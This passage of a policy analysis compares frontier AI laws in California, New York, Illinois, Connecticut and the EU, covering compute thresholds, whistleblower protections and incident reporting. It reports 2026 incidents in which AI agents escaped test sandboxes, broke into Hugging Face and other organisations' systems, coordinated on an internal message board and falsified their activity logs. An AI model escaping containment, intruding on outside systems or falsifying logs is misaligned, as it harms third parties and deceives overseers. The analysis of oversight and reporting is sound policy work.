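Legislators had a company like Alder in mind, and the law works roughly as they intended in its case. However, the $1 million penalty is small for Alder, which earns that much about every 26 minutes. The maximum EU fine for a company of its size would be $600 million. Alder may worry more about the damage to its reputation from a lawsuit by the attorney general than about the penalty.

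At 2024 rental prices, Birch's training run would have cost about $250 million, five times its revenue, so it probably relies on investors. Birch must report incidents and may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk, but the penalty clause applies only to large developers, so the state would have little leverage if Birch failed to report an incident. Birch would become a large developer if its revenue passed $500 million in a calendar year, or immediately if a company with that much revenue took control of it, because the law counts affiliates' revenue together.

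Cedar's new model is more capable than its old one, but it falls outside nearly every duty in the table. Cedar remains a large frontier developer because it "has trained" a frontier model, but SB 53 requires a framework only for the company's frontier models, and the new model isn't one. The whistleblower clauses are the main exception, because they define catastrophic risk by reference to foundation models of any size. Cedar's status is less certain in Illinois, where the law defines a frontier developer as someone who "trains" a frontier model, in the present tense.

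How Cedar built the new model also matters, because the state laws count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If Cedar had instead spent the 8 × 10^25 operations on training its old model further, the total would have been 2.3 × 10^26 and every duty would have applied. If it trained the new model from scratch on text that the old one generated, the definition does not expressly require it to add the old model's compute.

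Cedar's position is realistic. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Epoch AI estimates, Cedar's new model should match one trained a year earlier with 2.4 × 10^26 operations. Anthropic also says it has built frontier models below the threshold. The EU's rules would still cover Cedar's new model, because its training compute is eight times the EU threshold.

California's legislature expected its law to miss some dangerous models. In its findings, it warned that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation. That warning doesn't apply to Cedar, a large company whose new model is at the frontier. An entity-based trigger like Ball and Ramakrishnan's would have covered Cedar if the duties applied to everything the company built.

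The California Department of Technology must recommend updated definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The definition of a frontier model should cover models at the frontier, which favours adding a capability test. But the department must also aim for definitions that are simple, that developers can apply before training, and that outsiders can verify. Heim and Koessler ranked compute above capability tests on all three of these criteria.

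### The fear of a regulatory cliff

A threshold can also change how developers behave. Under the state laws, a developer has no duties for a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations, but would have the full set if it used 2 percent more compute. Critics of fixed thresholds call this a regulatory cliff and fear that companies will stop training early or rearrange their runs to stay below the threshold.

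In the three states, a small developer that crosses the compute threshold takes on only two duties, which are to publish a brief report and to disclose grave incidents. The revenue test creates a larger jump. A frontier developer with $499 million in revenue needs no framework, while one with $501 million needs a framework, regular summaries for the state and, from 2028, an audit in Illinois. The cost still looks modest beside a training run of more than $100 million, especially for a company that already writes most of these documents. Such a company would have little reason to release a weaker model to avoid the paperwork.

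The fear that companies will limit training runs to avoid the law is more plausible for a company like Cedar, which can stay below the threshold without giving up any capability. As algorithms improve, companies lose less capability by staying below it, and an outsider can't tell whether a company chose a smaller run for legal or technical reasons. Crossing the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations brings a larger increase in duties, because the developer must then test the model and reduce its risks.

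### What outsiders can see of compliance

SB 53 had been in force for six months when Illinois passed its law. DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) had predicted that SB 53 would be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States. The law probably had limited immediate effect on the largest companies because, as the legislature noted, they already published safety frameworks. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) still describes mandatory transparency as the right starting point, partly because it holds developers to their safety commitments.

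The published documents are the easiest part to check, since anyone can see whether a framework exists and mentions all ten subjects. But the statutes set no standard for judging the quality of its contents, so independent groups have turned to the EU Code for one. METR (2025), which tests frontier models, outlined a framework and marked the parts that come from the Code or the Act. The outline includes scientific standards in testing, open-ended tests for unexpected behaviour, safety margins, and a log of changes to the framework. A document could satisfy SB 53 without most of these. The Future of Life Institute also uses the Code's rules as a reference for its indicator on how companies report serious incidents.

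A well-written framework may also have little influence on what a company does. The retreats from safety commitments that ARI described in 2026 are a reason to doubt that influence, although the two years it covered fell mostly before SB 53 took effect. The law would have required companies to publish a justification for openly announced retreats, which would at least have given outsiders something to examine.

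Incident reporting is much harder to judge from outside. Individual reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first summary isn't due until 1 January 2027. New York's first summary is due a year later, and Illinois's in 2029. The summaries will be anonymized and combine incidents from perhaps five to ten companies. If the total is zero, readers won't know whether nothing went wrong, the definition of an incident was too narrow, or a company failed to report.

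As in California, the attorney general has almost all the enforcement power in New York and Illinois, and both states expressly bar private lawsuits over violations, according to Wilson Sonsini. In Europe, developers have had duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information, inspect models or order recalls until 2 August 2026, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Developers there therefore faced no threat of a penalty during the first year.

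### The federal attempt to displace the state laws

The states were legislating despite opposition from the White House. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous, and called for a federal law that would override many of them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so California's law took effect three weeks later as planned. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after the order.

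Pritzker presented the Illinois law as a substitute for federal action. At the signing, he said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation", the Daily Herald reported. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS saw a consensus emerging around published safety frameworks despite the federal opposition, and listed similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

California's SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and California, New York and Illinois can all accept an equivalent federal system of incident reporting in place of their own. New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois would also accept compliance with federal rules in place of its whole act, but only if those rules required independent audits at least as strict as its own. California and Illinois both barred local governments from regulating frontier models separately.

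Because the state texts are so similar, they also became a model for the federal law that might replace them. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI proposed on 2 June 2026 that Congress write their main provisions into federal law and then override the states, a plan OpenAI called "reverse federalism". A company operating nationwide would then have one set of deadlines and report to one agency. The public could lose protections, depending on which provisions survived. For example, a federal law based on SB 53 alone would remove Illinois's audits before the first one took place.

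A later bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would override state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting, and its sponsor's summary names all three state laws. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the bill does not make this override depend on the federal duties. If a court struck down the federal transparency rules, the state laws could remain overridden with nothing to replace them.

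## Whistleblower protection, 2024 to 2026

Companies write their own safety frameworks and incident reports, so if one conceals a danger, outsiders often learn of it only from an insider. In 2024, former OpenAI staff said the company had made speaking out very expensive. William Saunders, who had worked on an OpenAI safety team, resigned that February. In June, he and 12 others from OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn About Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which urged companies to end practices that discourage whistleblowing. In September, he told a US Senate hearing about OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, in which departing employees promised not to criticise the company or reveal that they had signed. The San Francisco Public Press quotes him as saying that anyone who refused to sign would "lose all the equity you had in the company".

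Whistleblower protection needs a compute threshold less than any other duty in frontier AI law. Transparency laws have to specify which models require a report, but protection from retaliation covers people, and what they know can be just as important when the model is small. An engineer who learns that a biology model trained with 10^24 operations can design a dangerous pathogen needs protection as much as one who learns this about a model trained with a hundred times as much compute. California and Connecticut nevertheless limited their AI-specific protections to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations.

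### Dangers that break no law

California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. Suppose a researcher finds that a model gives useful help with a biological weapon, and her managers decide to release it anyway. If no law forbids the release, she has no violation to report, and section 1102.5 doesn't protect her. The statute also doesn't cover contractors. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that AI companies often use contractors to red-team and evaluate their models.

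Governor Newsom's working group wanted to close both gaps. Its March 2025 draft report recommended also protecting people who report conduct that may not break existing law, such as a company's failure to follow its own safety policies, according to PYMNTS's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Report on Foundation Model Regulation* (2025). Early drafts of SB 53 covered employees, contractors and board members, but amendments in the first week of September 2025 removed contractors, board members and most ordinary staff.

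Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which co-sponsored the bill, told the Public Press that AI companies feared bad publicity and the loss of trade secrets. He thought that if too many people had protection, some would use it unfairly. These are reasonable arguments against protecting everything an employee might tell a newspaper, but they are weaker against protecting reports to the attorney general, who isn't a competitor and has no obvious reason to publish a company's secrets.

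### Who may report what under SB 53

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to a "covered employee", which Public.law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". It's unclear how many people this includes, and a court may have to decide. LawAI thinks it could mean only a company's safety team, or it could extend to anyone who works on information security, because stolen model weights can lead to a critical safety incident.

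A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, even if nothing illegal has occurred in the latter case. According to the statute's text on FindLaw, the employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" the report and must make it to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem. The developer may not retaliate or use a contract to prevent such a report.

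SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk, which by definition hasn't happened yet. The Public Press says the law protects employees only after harm has occurred, but the statute doesn't support this. The newspaper seems to have mistaken the list of critical safety incidents, most of which involve actual harm, for the list of things employees may report. The list is used to determine which employees are covered.

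The threshold for protection is still high. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would not meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk. A risk of hundreds of deaths in separate incidents over time might not meet it either, because the harm must come from a single incident. The definition also excludes a cyberattack that a person directs with a model's help, regardless of its size. Employees rarely have the evidence to estimate casualties from a new technology, so some who would qualify for protection may stay silent because they can't be sure that they do.

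Section 1102.5 still protects staff who aren't covered employees, and SB 53 made that section more useful by creating new violations to report. Any employee with reasonable cause can tell the attorney general if a large developer skips a test it promised in its framework, makes a misleading statement about the framework, or fails to report a critical safety incident. Much of the protection for whistleblowers therefore comes from SB 53's publication duties, which make it illegal for a developer to break the promises in its framework.

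Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can raise concerns anonymously. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and share reports quarterly with its officers and directors, except those whom a report accuses. Employees need only good faith to use the channel, but they need reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. An employee who reported an honest but poorly founded worry could therefore have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them. LawAI thinks companies could often identify who wrote a report, since few people may have access to the channel, and the law doesn't explicitly forbid companies from trying.

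### Suing over retaliation

SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove than most wrongs. Suppose a safety engineer reports a skipped test in March and loses her job in layoffs in April. She must show that her report more likely than not contributed to her dismissal, though it needn't have been the main reason. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a much stricter standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons.

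A whistleblower can also ask for a court order before the case is decided. To get one, she must show reasonable cause to believe that the company violated the law, and the judge must consider whether her treatment would deter her colleagues from speaking up. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. If she wins, the court may make the company pay her legal fees, and LawAI says she could recover damages too. Tech Policy Press criticises the law for omitting a proper limitation period and set of remedies, though some of the remedies come from older parts of the Labor Code.

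The state Labor Commissioner can fine a company up to $10,000 for violating the whistleblower rules, compared with up to $1 million for failing to publish a required document. A large frontier developer would worry much more about a lawsuit from the employee, but the employee has to be willing to sue.

If SB 53 had existed in 2024, Saunders could not have counted on it for much protection. He had already left OpenAI, and the law doesn't mention former employees. He signed a public letter, and the law doesn't protect public disclosure even when danger is imminent. He testified to Congress, which LawAI thinks may not count as a "federal authority". OpenAI might not have qualified as a frontier developer, since no company had officially reported a model trained with more than 10^26 operations by July 2024. According to the Public Press, the law also doesn't address taking back equity, which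 was the threat he described.

### New York relies on its labour law

The text of New York's RAISE Act changed, so sources disagree about whether it protects whistleblowers. Whistleblower Network News described the version proposed in 2025, which required employers to post notices of employees' rights and let employees seek injunctions. The final text from the New York State Senate has no section on retaliation. Davis Polk, a law firm, lists "the absence of whistleblower protections" among the act's differences from California's law. CSIS compared nine frameworks, including Illinois's SB 315 and the EU Code of Practice, and found whistleblower protections in most, but not in RAISE or the voluntary commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024.

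Workers in New York are still protected because the RAISE Act leaves existing rights in place. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law covers anyone who reports a practice they reasonably believe breaks the law or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety" (reproduced in Case Western Reserve University's *NY Whistleblower Law*, 2025). The section requires no minimum number of deaths. The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* defines employees to include former employees and individual contractors.

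A contractor who tests models in New York is better protected than one in California, even though only California's AI law has a whistleblower clause. But an employee in California can go straight to the attorney general, while one in New York must normally try in good faith to tell a supervisor before going to a public body.

### Connecticut, Congress and the EU

Connecticut took the opposite approach to New York, enacting protection for AI whistleblowers in May 2026 without requiring developers to publish frameworks or report incidents. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) applies to companies that train, or intend to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Its protections took effect on 1 October, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026), and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to set up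 an anonymous internal channel.

The Connecticut text follows California's closely but is weaker in several places. It forbids developers to make or enforce a rule or contract that allows retaliation, whereas California forbids the retaliation itself. Connecticut's definition of catastrophic risk omits a model's escape from human control. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, and the act's enforcement clause mentions only the attorney general, so an employee would need another law to provide a right to sue. CBIA, the state's main business group, objected in *Sweeping AI, Online Safety Bill Impacts All Industries* that Connecticut already protected employees who raise public safety concerns. If so, the new act adds little besides the internal channel and the notices.

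In Congress, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties. According to his office's release, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, the bill would protect current and former AI employees who make disclosures to the federal government, including Congress. It would have covered Saunders's testimony much more clearly than SB 53 would have. The bill went to the Senate committee on health, education, labor and pensions, and Grassley's office later announced that 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman in support. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, showed no further progress as of June 2026.

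The AI Act applies the EU's general whistleblower directive to reports of breaches of the Act. The directive covers contractors and former workers, and it can protect people who go public if there is an imminent danger. LawAI notes that it also protects family members, who may work in the same industry. But it mainly covers breaches of EU law, and the AI Act's heaviest duties for models normally start at 10^25 operations. A worker at a developer below that threshold has the same protection but fewer possible breaches to report.

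| Law | Compute threshold | Whom it protects | Does it cover lawful dangers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | None | Employees | No |
| California SB 53 | Employer has trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 | Employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents | Yes, if catastrophic |
| New York Labor Law, section 740 | None | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Yes |
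| Connecticut's 2026 act | Employer trains, or intends to train, a model above 10^26 | Mainly the same safety staff as SB 53 | Yes, if catastrophic |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not enacted) | None in the sponsor's description | Current and former AI employees | Yes, including security lapses |
| EU whistleblower directive, as applied to the AI Act | None, but many duties start at 10^25 | Employees, contractors and former workers | Mostly no |

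The thresholds in California and Connecticut apply to the employer. Once a company has trained one model with more than 10^26 operations, SB 53 protects its safety staff when they report a catastrophic risk from any of its foundation models, including small ones. The law's whistleblower section does not protect staff at a company that has never crossed the threshold. As of 26 January 2026, LawAI counted only two publicly known frontier developers, OpenAI and xAI. Other companies may have crossed the threshold without announcing it, and employees who don't know how much compute their company has used for training can't easily tell whether the law applies.

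### Could whistleblowers replace a trigger?

Insiders can notice dangers that no threshold would catch. If any employee could safely report any dangerous model, a legislature might not need to decide in advance which models to regulate, provided someone had the power to act on the reports. Cedar, the imaginary company, has an old model above 10^26 and a stronger new one below it. A covered employee who thinks the new model could help someone make a biological weapon can legally tell California's attorney general, and Cedar can't legally punish her for it. But most of SB 53's other duties don't apply to that model, so Cedar may have broken no rule. LawAI says the attorney general has no clear mandate to act without a violation, and the state's emergency office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour.

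Whistleblowing also depends on the right person learning of the danger and deciding to speak. Speaking out can seriously harm that person. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's ethical AI team whom the company fired, told the 2024 Senate hearing that it is "you and you alone" against a rich company and its lawyers. A law can make retaliation more expensive, but it can't make the next employer hire someone with a reputation for speaking out. Regulators can't rely on such reports either, because a lack of them may mean that a company is safe or that nobody dared to report a danger.

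Insiders are more useful for checking whether a model has crossed a compute threshold than as a replacement for the threshold. Outsiders can't easily verify a developer's training compute, but some of its engineers know the figure. If a company claimed that a model had stayed below 10^26 operations and published no transparency report, an engineer who knew the claim was false could report the violation.

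### The first cases and the November 2026 proposal

No suit under SB 53's whistleblower section appears to have become public by December 2026. The closest case is Devin Kim's suit against xAI. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports his claim that he repeatedly told supervisors the company was neglecting safety in its Grok chatbot, and that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leaders. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. *Former xAI Engineer Sues After Being Fired for Raising Grok Safety Concerns*, an account by the law firm Blumenthal Nordrehaug Bhowmik De Blouw, discusses the suit under section 1102.5 instead. If the court applies that section, Kim will need to connect his complaints to a suspected violation of law, a requirement that SB 53 relaxed for catastrophic risks.

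The first prominent accusation that a company had broken SB 53 came from an outside watchdog group. In February 2026, the group claimed that OpenAI had violated the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied.

That September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could "kill all humans", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). SB 53 doesn't expressly protect former employees or public warnings, so it was unclear whether the law protected him. The warning added to the public alarm that led Newsom to order new recommendations on AI safety later that month.

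Newsom released them on 18 November, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports. According to CalMatters, the four experts who advised on them recommended extending the existing whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, along with proposals for audits and emergency shutdowns. This would help people who test models on contract and those who, like Saunders, speak out after leaving. The extension would need a new statute, and legislators could not introduce bills until 7 December. Unless legislators also changed the definition of a frontier developer, SB 53 would still not protect a contractor who reported a danger that broke no law at a company that had never crossed 10^26.

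## July to November 2026: the incidents the laws did not catch

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI tools. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack and had switched off their usual safety filters, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The agents escaped from a closed test environment onto the internet and, by OpenAI's account, chose Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, then announced it on 16 July. Some days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

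*California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), an article for the news site Mission Local, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board inside OpenAI's systems and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents also falsified parts of their activity logs.

Anthropic said in July that Claude models had left their test environments and entered the systems of three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. By September, Meta had disclosed unauthorised behaviour by its agents, and Reuters had linked OpenAI to agents that hijacked a German website in May. OpenAI also disclosed that an unreleased model had left its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site.

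California's SB 53 had been in force for six months when the agents attacked Hugging Face. The law lists unsupervised cyberattacks among the ways an AI catastrophe could happen, but state officials said it did not require a report of this attack.

### Which governments could expect a report

California had the only state law in force. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027 and use California's list of reportable incidents, so an identical attack next year would probably be treated the same way there. It might have been treated differently under New York's earlier, longer list. When Governor Newsom signed SB 53, ITPro's *California has finally adopted its AI safety law* noted that New York's planned law, by contrast, would have required reports of potential serious harm before any incident took place.

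If the attack had qualified, the deadline would have depended on when OpenAI discovered its role. If that was 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI would have had to report to California's Office of Emergency Services by 4 August. Under the 72-hour rule in New York and Illinois, the report would have been due on 23 July.

The EU's rules are less clear. A leading model of 2026 very probably exceeds the EU's compute threshold, but the EU's definition of a serious incident fits cyberattacks poorly. A developer that followed the European Commission's wider reading of the definition would have reported within the 2 to 15 days that the Code of Practice allows, depending on the kind of harm, while one that relied on the narrower reading could have argued that it did not have to report at all.

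OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but KQED's account doesn't identify them. The public can't easily check whether OpenAI filed anything under SB 53, because the California Legislature made incident reports confidential.

### Why SB 53 did not apply

All but one of the events that SB 53 makes reportable involve actual harm. OpenAI lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense of the phrase, but under the law a loss of control is reportable only if someone is injured or killed. Nobody is known to have been hurt, and no public estimate of the damage is anywhere near a billion dollars, the law's threshold for a catastrophe.

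Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. His office later said that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

Legislators had narrowed the definition shortly before they passed the bill. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the changes made to satisfy opponents, one of which reduced certain categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm". A California Senate press release from the bill's author, Scott Wiener, had given "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of what companies would have to report, and the attack on Hugging Face fits both.

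The change also fits badly with the law's stated purpose. In the findings that AGORA reproduces, the legislature said timely incident reports were essential for the government to respond to emerging advanced capabilities that might threaten the public. An unsupervised attack by hundreds of cooperating agents is strong evidence of such a capability. If the government learns of the attack only after someone dies, most of the benefit of reporting is lost.

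The state's answer is less secure on one clause, which covers models that deceive their developer. Such deception counts only if it shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Some descriptions leave out these conditions, including National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), which mentions only deception that subverts safety controls. Under that description, the falsified logs would almost certainly have been reportable.

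The law's exclusion for evaluations applies only to the deception clause, and only when the test is designed to bring out deception of the developer. KQED's statement that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running is therefore too broad. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking and didn't ask the agents to leave the test environment or hide what they were doing. OpenAI could reply that a hacking test with the filters off encourages a model to get around all kinds of controls, including OpenAI's own.

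It would also matter whether the deception showed an increased risk of catastrophe or only of smaller hacks. The number of agents and their choice of an outside target suggest an increased risk of catastrophe, so OpenAI arguably owed California a report, at least once it knew about the logs. Snow gave his answer about two weeks before METR and the research group Redwood published their findings in late August. If OpenAI learned of the falsified logs by the time those findings were published, its 15 days would have run out by mid-September.

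### Did the compute threshold fail too?

SB 53 requires an incident report only if the model involved was trained with more than 10^26 operations. OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of GPT-5.6 Sol or the unreleased model. In October 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that outside analysts put only a few models above the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. This suggests that OpenAI is a frontier developer, but it doesn't settle whether these two models are frontier models, because newer models don't always use more training compute. OpenAI used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5.

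It is even more doubtful that Anthropic's models met the compute threshold, since the company says most of its 2026 models fell below it. If the models that entered the three organisations were among those, SB 53 would not have required a report, however much damage they did.

People also use "threshold" to mean either the seriousness of an incident or the amount of training compute, which makes the diagnosis harder to follow. Snow meant seriousness, as does CalMatters when it says that advocates want the threshold lowered to cover more incidents like the hackings. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies had met SB 53's thresholds when it passed. Mission Local takes this to be about incidents, but it fits training compute at least as well, because she was describing which companies met a threshold on a particular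 date. If she meant compute, she disagreed with the analysts Carnegie cited. She also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

California's own review, "AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond", which Newsom released in November, should help to settle which part failed. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote it with the Office of Emergency Services. An Anthropic researcher has claimed that the review attributes the failure to reliance on the 10^26 threshold, but the recommendations that have drawn the most attention concern reporting instead. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, says that companies would have to report any loss of control, whether or not it hurt anyone, and would usually have two days instead of 15. In August, the Office of Emergency Services had defended the absence of this reporting duty, which it has now helped to recommend. CalMatters'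 *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* also lists wider and faster reporting, and neither account includes a lower compute threshold among the main proposals.

The definition of an incident is the better-supported explanation. On the state's reading, the definition alone was enough to exclude the Hugging Face attack, even if both models were far above 10^26. The compute threshold may also have excluded the attack, and it probably excluded some incidents at Anthropic. A report was due only if the model was large enough and the event was on the list, so fixing one condition would not have made an incident reportable if it still failed the other.

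### Changing the number and changing the definition

If California had set its threshold at 10^25 operations and kept the same list of incidents, OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would very probably all have been covered. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had already exceeded that threshold two years earlier, and leading developers have mostly trained with more compute since. But the state would have received no more incident reports, unless it accepted the argument about deception, because nobody died and the damage was far below a billion dollars.

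The lower threshold would have had some indirect effects, because large developers would have had to extend their safety frameworks and confidential risk summaries to the smaller models. If a company promised in its framework to monitor such tests and didn't, the attorney general could have sought a penalty. This might have prevented an incident or helped to punish a careless company, but the state wouldn't have learned from it that an attack had occurred.

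Suppose the threshold had stayed at 10^26 and the law had required developers to report any loss of control. OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face incident if either model involved was above the threshold. The state would have had to accept OpenAI's compute figure or find a way to check it. Some of Anthropic's incidents might have gone unreported only because its engineers had trained a strong model efficiently enough to stay below the threshold.

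| Compute threshold | SB 53's definition of an incident | Any loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | No report on Hugging Face, unless the deception clause applies | Report if a model involved was above 10^26, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed |
| 10^25 | Same result, with more models covered by frameworks and risk summaries | Reports very probably due from OpenAI and Anthropic |

Only the last combination would have been likely to cover these cases. An entity-based trigger that applied to every model a large developer builds would have done the same, without anyone needing to know the training compute.

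A wider definition also has drawbacks. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, says models will in certain circumstances try to break out of test environments. If every failed attempt counts as a loss of control, a state office could receive many reports of events that ended harmlessly. Governor Newsom's working group had recommended a short list for this reason.

In August, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This test is narrower, but OpenAI proposed it for a duty to monitor models, not a duty to report. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the company had originally opposed the law. The table applies both definitions to the known incidents and assumes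 that every model was above the compute threshold. It includes an April case in which a researcher asked an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to leave a closed system, and the model then reached the wider internet.

| Incident | First made public by | Any loss of control? | OpenAI's narrower test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos reaches the wider internet | Anthropic | Arguable, since a researcher had asked it to get out | Probably not |
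| Agents hijack a German website | Reuters | Yes | Depends on what they could read |
| Unreleased OpenAI model posts to GitHub | OpenAI | Yes | Probably not |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | Anthropic | Yes | Probably |
| Meta's agents enter outside systems | Meta | Yes | Probably |

The narrower test would spare the state many reports of trivial escapes. It would also exclude the GitHub case, in which a model left its test environment shortly before the public learned that other models had done something much worse. Reports of such near misses may be the most useful ones for a government trying to spot a trend.

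### How the facts came out

No incident in the table became public because of a frontier AI law. Developers were the first to disclose four of the six, a victim disclosed one, and journalists uncovered the other. One defense of the existing arrangement is that voluntary disclosure worked. Within about six weeks of the attack, the public had accounts from Hugging Face and OpenAI and a detailed report from METR and Redwood, to whom OpenAI had given access.

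If a compulsory report to California had been the only disclosure, the public might know less than it does now. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, a report under SB 53 must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it in "a short and plain statement" and say whether it involved internal use. The state may pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but this list doesn't include the company that was hacked.

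Faster disclosure isn't a strong argument for mandatory reporting in this case either. The deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI spoke publicly within days of connecting the attack to its own test, so even a two-day deadline would have made little difference. SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, but the attack would still have had to meet the law's definition for Hugging Face to report it as one.

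The defence is much weaker for the German website. Agents hijacked it in May, and the public learned of OpenAI's connection only when Reuters reported it on 4 September. If OpenAI had discovered the hijacking at the time, a two-day deadline would have required it to report to the state by early June, at least three months before the Reuters story and more than a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Officials could then have asked what OpenAI was doing to contain its agents, though this might not have prevented anything.

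OpenAI also controlled what the outside investigators could examine. According to Mission Local, they could review only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Their report could therefore explain the agents' behaviour much better than it could explain OpenAI's. Calvin praised the report but said it left open "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it". Members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI, with little success.

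Voluntary disclosure also depends on who notices first. Hugging Face, a technology company, caught the intruders before OpenAI realised they were its own agents. A victim with weaker security might never have noticed. KQED observed in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and that silence from other developers proved little. Meta, then among the silent companies, disclosed its own incidents within weeks. Once one company's incidents are public, the publicity may encourage others to check their records or admit what they already know.

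ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports and tips. This was partly right, since the press and a victim both supplied facts that had not come out through the law's reporting requirements. However, ARI was worried about companies that break the law, and it isn't clear that any company did so in these cases. Even an honest company doesn't have to report an event that the reporting duty excludes.

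*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, still describes SB 53 as a critical first step because it generates evidence for later policy. The report says California must now ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. This criticism is fair because the law's main purpose was to gather evidence.

### Would SB 1047 have done better?

Wiener believes that SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the Hugging Face attack because the bill included several ways for the state to get involved. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that the bill would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Calvin thinks it could also have required companies to do more to prevent a loss of control.

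SB 1047 required outside audits, and an auditor might have asked about the irregular activity in May, although an annual audit could easily have come too late. The bill imposed heavier duties but also used the 10^26 threshold, so it wouldn't have applied to either model if OpenAI had trained both with less compute. Wiener's claim therefore depends on compute figures that OpenAI hasn't published.

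Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the law requires a yearly review only of which models and developers it covers, not of its list of incidents, the part that mattered most here. Newsom therefore ordered a review of the list in September, asking state agencies how to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, two members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they had no regrets. Khanna blames reinforcement learning for the attack and would prefer a federal institute with power over it.

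### The lawsuit and the EU's power to ask questions

Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation into OpenAI and sued the company the week Newsom released the recommendations. CalMatters describes the suit as an attempt to hold OpenAI legally responsible for cyberattacks by its agents. According to Wiener's press release, SB 53 creates no new liability for harm caused by AI, so a claim for the damage itself has to rest on other law.

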